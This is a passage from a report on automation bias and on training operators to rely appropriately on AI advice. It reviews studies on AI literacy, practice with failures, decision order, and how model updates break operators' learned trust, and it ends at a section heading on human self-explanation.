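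Two more groups would show whether physicians trusted the machine too much or just believed something plausible. One group would work without advice, and the other would get the same errors from a human source. The patient suffers equally in either case, but the distinction matters for training because a course about language models will do little for people who would believe the same mistake from anyone.

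### AI literacy and confidence

People sometimes misjudge their own AI literacy. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, asked 410 human resources managers in Germany to rate theirs, with items such as "I can explain how AI applications make decisions". The managers then studied a screen showing an AI system's ranking of job applicants, first without an explanation and then with one of three kinds: the features that mattered most, counterfactuals, or the general criteria behind the ranking. Each time, they answered five factual questions with "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Someone who guessed would get 1.67 right on average.

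| Average correct answers out of five, without → with the explanation | Low self-rated literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

In all three groups, the managers who rated their own literacy highest understood the plain screen worst. Kalff and Simbeck suggest that these managers were overconfident. They may also have been less willing to answer "you can't tell", which was the right answer when the screen did not contain the information.

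Managers with medium or high self-rated literacy found the screens with explanations more useful and trustworthy, but in most cases they did not understand them better. The large gain from 1.98 to 3.35 is an exception, but part of it may be a return to normal, because that group started close to guessing and well below the other managers with the same self-rated literacy. Nobody in the study received training, so it provides little evidence of what a good course can do. It does suggest that an employer should not decide who needs training by asking staff how much they know.

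*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI literacy lesson of about 15 minutes changed people's behaviour. Participants played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated model answers, and chose which of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no particular cause, or promoted certain hotels. No real money was involved.

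The role-play reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent, a result that only just reached statistical significance. If the chatbot would have persuaded half of a group before the lesson, it would persuade about 37 per cent afterwards. AI literacy scores also rose, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade, so the questionnaire evidently did not measure whatever made the role-play effective.

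The chatbots became less persuasive in all three situations, including the request for charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether it is manipulative or legitimate. That kind of resistance can lead an operator to reject good advice. If 80 out of 100 pump warnings are right, an operator who starts rejecting one in ten at random dismisses eight right warnings for every two wrong ones.

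### Experience in the job

Knowledge of the task protects operators better than knowledge of AI, at least in some studies. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) shows the limits of that protection. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

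Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. All three groups could do the task, but even the most experienced lost nearly half their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong.

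A much larger experiment has since found physicians more resistant to wrong advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes the study, which Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave a convincing reason for a wrong answer. Despite their medical training, medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

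Xu's explanation is that experts can compare the tool's reasons with what they already know, while novices treat those reasons as part of the evidence. This fits the earlier findings on mazes and logic questions, where people benefited from explanations they could check. The radiologists saw only a suggested rating, with no argument to check, and they had just learned to trust the system from ten correct suggestions. Either the lack of an argument or this learned trust could explain why they did so much worse, although the tasks also differed.

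### Practising with failures

People who stop checking advice after a run of correct answers might start again if they see a few failures during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The automated aid was not AI in the current sense, but it did a similar job to the pump system. It raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check all of this by clicking on gas flows, tank levels and other readings.

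The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, it worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of ten faults, and the researchers made sure those students found out.

During the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80 per cent failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later on, the difference had almost gone (22 and 18 per cent), apparently because the first group had learned from one real failure what the warning had not taught them.

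But practice with missed alarms did not protect students against false advice. At the end of the test the aid named the wrong fault, and 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, in nearly equal proportions in the two groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who had practised with false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function an operator relies on.

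Most of the students who ordered the wrong repair had not checked every reading they needed. About one in five had checked them all but still followed the aid's wrong advice. More checking would not have helped this group, because they already had the evidence on their screens. Similarly, people in the Wikipedia experiment wrote correct lessons about an AI's weak topics but did not always follow them.

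The experiment had only about a dozen students in each group, and they took the test on the same day as the training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such research, was more pessimistic, concluding that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The evidence supports this if "prevent" means eliminate. But cutting missed faults from 80 to 18 per cent is still a large improvement, even if the benefit covers only one kind of error.

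There is still little evidence on how well this works for language models, which can fail in many more ways than a fault detector. Medical schools have started to experiment with it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year students heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI and then worked with a chatbot.

### Warnings at the moment of decision

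Operators have to remember their training when they need it, whereas a change to the screen or the procedure affects every case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept the training and changed the display in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They recruited 72 physicians with at least ten hours of structured training on language models, according to the trial's listing on DecenTrialz, a recruitment site. All 72 could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

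Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test, as a guide to its general performance. The other was a rating of its recommendation for the current case, averaged across three language models from different families and shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

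The gain shows that training had left room for improvement, but it doesn't show that the cues made the physicians think harder. A red light is new evidence about the case, so a physician who simply obeyed it would catch errors by deferring to three models instead of one. Qazi and colleagues also tested both cues together, so the general accuracy figure may have contributed nothing to the gain.

The lights may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models had no reason to share them. When a language model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may well make the same one and show a green light. The results also don't show that the cues removed about half of the 14-point loss in the 2025 trial, because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT, and the 2026 trial had no group with error-free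 advice.

Even so, outside evidence of this kind has an advantage over an explanation, because the explanation comes from the system whose answer is in doubt. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent).

Another approach is to make operators think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called such measures cognitive forcing functions. A system can delay its advice, show it only on request, or require people to record their own decision first. In their experiment, these measures reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did. But people trusted and liked the systems less, so an employer that chooses a system by asking staff which one they like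 will tend to choose one that does less to prevent overreliance. The benefit also went mostly to people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. The people most likely to accept advice without thinking may therefore gain the least.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Requiring operators to decide before they see the AI's answer is the simplest of these measures, and the evidence on it conflicts. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Explanations that came first influenced the physicians particularly strongly, even though they generally resisted bad advice. A 2022 study of veterinary radiologists likewise found that those who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI.

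*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Making a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 1.6, with or without explanations. The experiment reused the student drop-out task from the team's earlier one. Of the 298 people who finished, about half saw the suggestion immediately, while the others made a first choice, saw the suggestion and then made a final choice. Those who chose first took an average of 16.4 minutes to complete the whole study, compared with 13.8 for the rest.

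Spillner and colleagues had expected that any bias in their set-up would instead lead participants to ignore the AI, since people with nothing at stake could easily stick to their first choice. They suggest that people who had already put time into a decision were more open to the AI's advice afterwards. Some participants may also have made the same mistake as the AI on their own, in which case its agreement would have confirmed the mistake and given them little reason to look again.

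People's confidence in their first answer probably matters too. In the visual puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants rated their confidence from one to five before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching to its answer by 42 per cent. An experienced physician who decides first often has a firm diagnosis, while someone guessing whether a stranger will finish a degree has much less reason to be confident. Participants in the student study were right only 67 per cent of the time before they saw the suggestion. However, confidence also makes people reject correct advice when they are wrong.

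The studies also measured different things. Xu and colleagues found more deference when the AI went first, but deference is harmful only when the advice is wrong. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 American physicians on written cases, using a specially instructed version of GPT-4 that was better at the cases than they were. Physicians who saw its analysis first scored 85 per cent. Those who saw it second scored 82 per cent, up from 75 per cent before they consulted it. The three-point difference between the groups was not significant, although the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. With a strong system and no planted errors, a procedure that increases deference will look good on average, but it could do badly on the few cases where the system fails.

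The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. When physicians went first, they pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had. A physician who sees their own diagnoses repeated may mistake them for an independent second opinion. To avoid this, a designer could record the physician's answer but withhold it from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

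## Training for models that change

What operators learn about where an AI system goes wrong applies to one version of the system doing one kind of work. If the system changes and nobody tells them, they may keep overriding answers that are now right and accepting ones that are now wrong. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US military, warned that it would become increasingly difficult to train people to keep accurate mental models of systems that learn and change.

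### What changes and what goes out of date

A system can vary for its operator in several ways, and each one undermines a different part of what the operator knows.

| What varies | Pump example | What goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| A new version replaces the old one | The supplier installs version 3 | Where the system fails, and how often |
| The model keeps learning in use | It adjusts itself every night to the latest repair records | The same knowledge, but gradually |
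| The same input gets different answers | A language model advises a shutdown, then advises waiting when asked again | The belief that one try shows what the system will do |
| Working conditions change | The plant buys a new type of pump | Accuracy figures, and sometimes the list of weak spots |
| Explanations disagree | Two methods or two models rank different sensors first | The belief that the explanation on the screen is the only possible one |

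Training operators for a model that keeps learning is harder than training them for a replacement model, because there is no release date to schedule the training around. Operators may accept a new kind of error for weeks before anyone notices it.

Varying answers are a problem even before a model is updated. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) generated ten images from each prompt because the same prompt could produce quite different pictures. Variation also makes updates harder to judge. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly each time it is asked. If it is given the same set of questions twice, the second time it will miss about a fifth of those it first got right. This looks like the effect of a bad update, even though the model hasn't changed.

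An operator's rule for when to defer to the AI can still hold when working conditions change. In the earlier pump example, if start-ups rise from half of all warnings to 80 per cent, the AI's overall accuracy falls from 67.5 to 51 per cent, but operators should still trust it in steady running and overrule it at start-up. A new type of pump is a bigger problem because the old rule may not apply to it.

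### Update compatibility

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of how well a new version fits what people learned from the old one. Their workshop paper of the same year, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the formula:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σₓ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σₓ A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old model and h₂ is the new one. A is 1 if the model recommends the right action for case x, and 0 otherwise. Update compatibility, C, is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors.

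Suppose an old model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its 20 errors are all in cases of type B. Operators have learned to override it in those cases, and their own decisions are right 90 per cent of the time, so the team gets 80 + 18 = 98 cases right. A new model is right in 90 cases and errs only in 10 cases of type A. It is right in 70 of the 80 cases the old model got right, so compatibility is 87.5 per cent.

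| Constructed example, 100 cases | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, trained operators | 80 | 98 |
| New model, operators keep the old habit | 90 | 88 |
| New model, operators accept every answer | 90 | 90 |
| New model, operators retrained on both changes | 90 | 99 |

Operators who keep the old habit accept all 10 new errors and also change two right answers on type B cases to wrong ones. The team's performance drops by 10 points even though the model's has improved by 10.

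To reach 99, operators have to recognise the 10 bad cases among the 80 of type A and decide those themselves, again with 90 per cent accuracy. If the 10 look just like the other 70, the best score operators can reach is 92, by deciding every type A case themselves (72 correct) and accepting the AI's answer on type B (20 correct). A more accurate model can therefore be less useful to a well-trained team if its errors are harder to recognise.

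A compatibility of 87.5 per cent is the lowest possible score for these two models, because all 10 of the new model's errors are in cases the old one got right. When both models are very accurate, even the lowest possible score can look reassuring. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. An update raises its accuracy from 95 to 98 per cent, but it now errs on elderly patients, for whom the doctor had learned to trust it. If every error were new, compatibility would still be 93/95, or about 98 per cent. Trainers should therefore also ask what share of the new version's errors are new.

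A perfectly compatible update doesn't harm operators who keep their habits, but it may not help them either. If the new model had kept all 80 right answers and added 10 on type B cases, the team would still get 98 right, because operators would keep deciding those cases themselves.

The formula treats all cases alike for every user. Bansal and colleagues also define local compatibility, which requires only that the update introduce no new errors in cases where a particular user trusted the AI. An operator who had always checked type A cases personally would lose nothing from the new errors in those cases.

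### How people coped with an incompatible update

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with online workers in a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not defective. Players could accept its label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that always found the right answer but earned them nothing.

Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. The true labels were random, so nobody could get better at spotting defects, and the design therefore separated knowledge of the AI from skill at the task.

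After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For some players, it still failed on the same kinds of object, but less often. For others, it failed on only part of the old group, such as small blue squares, so the update was compatible. For the rest, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin used to label correctly.

Players with the incompatible update did worse than they would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin. Compatible updates improved performance. The disruption was temporary because players gradually learned the new pattern, but they saw the result of every decision immediately. The doctor in the hospital example might wait 30 days to learn whether a patient came back, so relearning would take much longer.

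The researchers also checked whether ordinary machine learning produces compatible updates. They trained models on 200 cases and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 per cent, even though the larger data set always produced a better model. The worst case was a simple statistical model for hospital deaths, whose updated version got 60 per cent of the earlier version's right answers wrong. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so the problem is probably smaller in practice.

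### Updates to language models

Newer research finds the same kind of loss in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared six pairs of successive open models released between 2023 and 2025. Each update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 points, but also made some correct answers wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. On one set of short programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

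Sheng and Lu call these losses negative flips. The negative flip rate is 1 − C, or 12.5 per cent in the constructed example.

Operators would benefit if the system could flag answers that an update was likely to have broken. The new model's confidence is an obvious signal to use. On multiple-choice questions that the old model had got right, the new model was less confident in a broken answer than in an unbroken one 82 to 85 per cent of the time (chance would give 50). But operators usually don't know which questions those are, and across all questions the figure fell to between 59 and 63 per cent. Other signals worked better for some programming and mathematics problems, but none was best in every case.

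Difficulty only partly explained which cases broke. On multiple-choice questions, they tended to be ones the old model had been unsure about, but this pattern was weaker for mathematics and weaker still for programming. Operators therefore can't rely on their memory of which cases used to cause trouble. The models in the study were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so the exact rates may not hold for the strongest current systems.

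Updates can also change things that users never thought to ask for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested several versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 against lists of requirements. Most results stayed the same or improved, but 22.9 per cent got worse. Results were nearly twice as likely to fall by more than 20 per cent when the prompt left the requirement unstated. One small update to GPT-4o made its answers 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim, which users who had always received skimmable answers would have had no reason to request. Operators who habitually state every important requirement would be less affected by such updates than those who rely on a prompt that happens to work today.

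The size of the loss depends on how people use the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether search results are relevant. In nearly all of its six model families, updates broke far more judgements with one prompt than with another. The study also found that returning to an older version can break more judgements than the upgrade did, so this is not a reliable way to undo an update, especially once operators have got used to the new model.

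Returning to the old model is not always possible. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that had to switch models because a provider was shutting down the one they used. A keyword search found mentions of something breaking in 41 per cent of the relevant code changes. The figure was 48 per cent for changes made after the shutdown and 29 per cent for those made before it, which is a reason to switch early.

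In 14 of 180 confirmed moves, the application failed without showing an error. One dog-identification feature answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A habit of noticing when different inputs get the same answer would help an operator catch that, but knowing the old model's weak spots would not.

### Whether users adapt without training

If people adjusted to each new version of a model by themselves, organisations could avoid retraining them. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) looked for signs of this in about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with chatbots in 2023 and 2024. Users settled into a personal way of phrasing requests within three to five sessions. Wording from their earliest sessions was 5 to 50 times more likely to reappear later.

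A new model seemed to weaken these habits. When GPT-4 became available beside GPT-3.5, 246 users tried both, and their first requests to GPT-4 differed noticeably in wording from their last requests to GPT-3.5. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign of renewed exploration. But the change in wording doesn't show that users tried a wider range of approaches with GPT-4, or that the new wording worked better. These users had also chosen to switch, whereas an operator at work may not know that the model has changed.

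*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found little change within individual users over time. Trends that looked like learning came mainly from newcomers with different habits. A manager who sees better use of an AI system in the months after an update could wrongly credit experienced staff with an improvement that came from new recruits.

People adapt when they can see their results straight away. In a December 2023 experiment by Jahani and colleagues, 1,893 participants made at least ten attempts to recreate a target picture with an image generator, either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. Those with DALL-E 3 did better. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. These prompts produced 51 per cent of the gain, and the other 49 per cent came from people writing prompts that suited the newer model.

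Each participant used the same model throughout, so none had old habits to unlearn. They could also compare every attempt with the target picture, whereas few operators can check an AI's answer against the truth so easily. In a third version, GPT-4 rewrote participants' prompts without their knowledge before DALL-E 3 received them, which removed 58 per cent of the gain. A hidden component meant to save users effort can evidently also make their adjustments less effective.

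Experienced users may resent having to adapt. Zhu and colleagues cite the backlash in 2025 when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some users complained that their usual prompts worked less well, although OpenAI described the new model as better.

### When the explanation changes

An update can change a model's reasons without changing its answers. Wang and Yin (2023) created this situation in *Watch Out for Updates*. Participants judged 15 cases with an AI system, were told that it had been updated, and judged 15 more. Each explanation named the two features that had contributed most to the AI's answer. The AI gave everyone the same answers, but the explanations after the update differed between groups. Some people saw the same pairs of features as before, some saw pairs with one feature changed, and others saw pairs that had almost nothing in common with the earlier ones.

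In one experiment, 361 people decided whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most knew little about. Changing the explanations had no reliable effect on their trust or on how often they followed the AI. In two others, 806 people predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Their trust rose when the explanations changed from apparently irrelevant features, such as the borrower's state, to sensible ones, such as income, and fell when the change went the other way. But they followed the AI's advice about as often as before.

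People who kept accepting the advice were not necessarily wrong, since the advice had not changed. But if a model's explanation switches from income to the month the loan was issued, something may have gone wrong with the model. People noticed the switch and felt less trust, but accepted the advice as before. Training would have to teach them how to respond, for example by checking the case against another source and reporting the change.

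Participants who understood the old explanations well thought the new model was more accurate when its explanations seemed to have changed more, even though they had received no information about its accuracy. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect any new version to be an improvement. They recommend highlighting what has changed in an explanation and saying why.

Most participants in the mushroom experiment knew little about the old model, so an update had little knowledge to disrupt. Only 98 of the 361 could answer three questions about the model's patterns, even though the researchers had chosen the first 15 cases to repeat just three patterns. Many operators may need better training on the current version before they need training on the next one.

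Explanations can also disagree while the model stays the same. Different methods of feature attribution often give different accounts of one answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured this in several ways, the simplest of which is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If one method gives vibration, temperature and current as the main reasons for a pump alarm, and another gives vibration, flow and time of day, their agreement is 1/3. The measure needs some care when a data set has few features. One data set in the study had only seven, so any two lists of five had to share at least three, and agreement could not fall below 0.6.

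Agreement was often poor when models had more features. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10 per cent of the time. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had seen such disagreements at work. In a follow-up study, 86 per cent of responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to resolve the disagreement.

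Operators shouldn't take a vote among the methods, because closely related methods may agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the study, some methods based on the same kind of calculation agreed strongly and consistently. When methods disagree, it is better to look at the case itself.

A supplier that switches explanation methods can also make operators' reading skills obsolete, even if the model stays the same. Different methods may use different scales for their scores, as LIME and Shapley methods do. Almost all the data scientists said that numbers from different methods were not comparable, so an operator who has learned that 0.6 is a high score would have to relearn what counts as high.

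### Designing the training

The National Academies' committee concluded that systems that change need better displays and explanations to make up for operators' mental models, which will inevitably become outdated. It also recorded a disagreement among researchers about when to provide this information. Some want it on the screen during the work, while others think operators under pressure will have no attention to spare and should get it in training or in a review afterwards.

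Explanations can solve only part of the problem. An operator who still thinks the model is reliable on type A cases will find the reasons it gives in those cases more convincing, so trainers also have to keep operators' beliefs about its reliability up to date.

Operators can use some skills with any version of a model, such as checking a claim against independent evidence, knowing what a highlight can and cannot show, and asking a language model the same question twice. Accuracy figures, failure patterns and deferral rules go out of date when the model changes. A sensible design would teach the skills in a longer course and put the rest in short lessons marked with a version number and date. Linja's rule cards, which each state one pattern of behaviour and its exceptions, would suit these lessons because a trainer can withdraw one card without rewriting the course.

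Before a new version goes into use, trainers can run it and the old version on the same past cases, for which they know the right answers. In the constructed example, both versions are right in 70 cases, the new version corrects the old one's errors in 20, and it makes new errors in 10. The lesson should concentrate on the 30 cases that changed. If the new errors have nothing recognisable in common, trainers can't teach operators a rule for spotting them, which is important when the organisation decides whether to accept the update.

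The test at the end should also concentrate on changed cases. Operators with the old habit get 88 of 100 cases right, and retrained operators get 99. On the 30 changed cases, the scores are 18 and 29, which makes the difference much clearer. A random test of 20 cases would contain none of the new errors about one time in eight. The test should also include some unchanged cases, to check whether operators have overreacted and stopped trusting the AI on type A altogether.

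Triggers for retraining operators include a new model version, a new explanation method, new equipment and a different group of patients or customers. Monitoring is needed to detect unannounced changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends rerunning tests after every update, however minor, and keeping a few "canary" cases that reveal a change in the model's characteristic behaviour. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that suppliers publish release notes but rarely disclose what has got worse. It proposes compatibility gates, which trigger a review when an update fails tests linked to particular risks. These gates could also trigger training.

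Operators' own decisions can reveal a change in the AI only if it affects how often they agree with it. In the example, operators used to disagree with the AI on nearly every type B case. After the update, they reach the same answer as the AI in 18 of 20, a shift a supervisor could easily spot. The new errors on type A don't cause a similar shift, because operators accept them. To find these errors, someone has to compare a sample of accepted answers with what actually happened.

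The rest of the training depends on a shared record of known failures. Each entry would give the version, an example, the date of the last test and whether the failure still occurs. Without such a record, knowledge of failures tends to stay with individuals, as Cai and colleagues found among the engineers of their cancer-grading system. Entries should stay in the record after a fix, since a later version or a return to an earlier one could bring the failure back.

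Each part of this design has some support, but none of the studies described here tested all of it. Operators should also see the new errors during practice, since the students in Bahner and colleagues' study learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail.

### Pilots and medical devices

Under US rules, pilots qualified on one variant of an aircraft may need "differences training" before they fly another. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades this training from level A to level E, according to how much the differences matter to the pilot. At level A, reading a bulletin may be enough. Level B adds aids such as computer lessons, and level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Training for AI operators could use a similar scale, with a short notice for a compatible update and supervised practice for one that introduces serious new errors.

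The method works only if the list of differences is complete. Pilots of the previous Boeing 737 could move to the 737 MAX after level B training that did not mention MCAS, software that could repeatedly push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA required simulator training before pilots could fly the aircraft again. Boeing knew that it had added MCAS, but the developer of a language model may not know which of the model's behaviours have changed until somebody tests them.

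A December 2022 law allows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise planned changes to a medical device through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

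This makes it quicker to improve a device, but clinicians could also face more frequent changes. A plan may even allow a device to adapt differently at different sites, so a radiologist who works in two hospitals might use two versions in one week. The guidance expects manufacturers to explain how they will inform users about changes. But informing users does less than training them, and a notice that average accuracy had risen would not have helped the operators in the constructed example. A plan would be more useful if it set a limit on new errors and described where they occur.

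### Changing the update instead of the operators

Retraining operators takes a lot of time. If 200 operators each need two hours of training for each of four updates a year, that comes to 1,600 working hours, not including lesson preparation. Developers also need time to adapt to new models. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model for the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a structured process with a set of tests.

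The benefit of updating a model and retraining its operators can also be smaller than it looks. In the constructed example, the team scored 98 with the old model, 88 after the update and 99 after retraining, so the update and retraining together gained one case in a hundred. An organisation should compare the retrained team with the team it had before the update, and sometimes it should keep the old version for as long as the supplier supports it.

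Another option is to make the new model more compatible in the first place. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to the usual measure of error that a model tries to reduce in training:

L_c = L + λ · D

L is the ordinary loss, and D is the same loss counted only over cases the old model got right. This gives those cases a weight of 1 + λ, so with λ = 2 a new error is penalized three times as heavily as an old one. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility while giving up little accuracy, but high compatibility required giving up more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but this encourages it to copy the old model's mistakes.

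Users have different experiences of a system, so no single update will suit them all equally. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users and got a better trade-off on average, though the benefit varied widely between users. Personalizing updates would also leave colleagues with different versions of the system, making a shared record of failures harder to keep.

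A system can also send risky cases back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this with a tenth of all cases. The old model got some of them wrong that the new one would have got right, so only one of the three examples they describe in detail showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points. To reduce disagreement between explanation methods, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods give more similar results. This would spare operators some confusion, but two explanations can agree and both be unfaithful.

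Most of these options are open only to whoever trains the model. A hospital or factory that rents a language model from a supplier can't choose λ, but it can ask for notice of changes, stay on a fixed version while that version is still available, and test the next version on its own cases before its operators have to use it.

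## The comparison with people who cannot fully justify their own actions

A mechanic walks past a cooling pump and says it doesn't sound right. She can't fully explain why, but her supervisor stops the pump because she is usually right. People rely on colleagues like her every day, so one could argue that operators don't need a full explanation from a machine either.

### The argument and its premises

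The argument has three premises:

1. People often cannot give the true causes of their own decisions.
2. Others rely on those decisions anyway, and often have good reason to.
3. A machine that cannot give the causes of its outputs is no worse than such a person in any way that matters for relying on it.

If all three are true, people should not require a full explanation as a condition of relying on a machine. A full explanation here means a complete and faithful account of how the machine produced its output, which systems that learn from data can rarely supply. The argument doesn't establish whether partial explanations are useful or whether any particular machine is good enough to rely on.

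Someone could accept the evidence about people and draw the opposite lesson, that organisations should rely less on unaided human judgement. Many organisations already do this by requiring a checklist or a second signature.

### False reports of one's own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed psychological research on whether people can report what influenced them, and added several small experiments. In one, which they presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, picked the best and gave their reasons. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

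In an older experiment, published in 1931, the psychologist Maier asked people to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he wandered about the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be no help. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

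Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions by considering what would plausibly cause them, not by observing their own thinking. In an experiment that supports this idea, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, and the omission made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Yet 86 per cent of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports about themselves were no more accurate than outsiders' guesses.

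On this theory, people are often right about their reasons, because the obvious cause is often the real one. An operator who stops a pump after seeing smoke can say why. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although the two researchers predicted what would have an effect no better than the participants did. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The experiments therefore show that people can be wrong about their reasons without noticing, but not how often this happens at work.

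### Defending a choice one did not make

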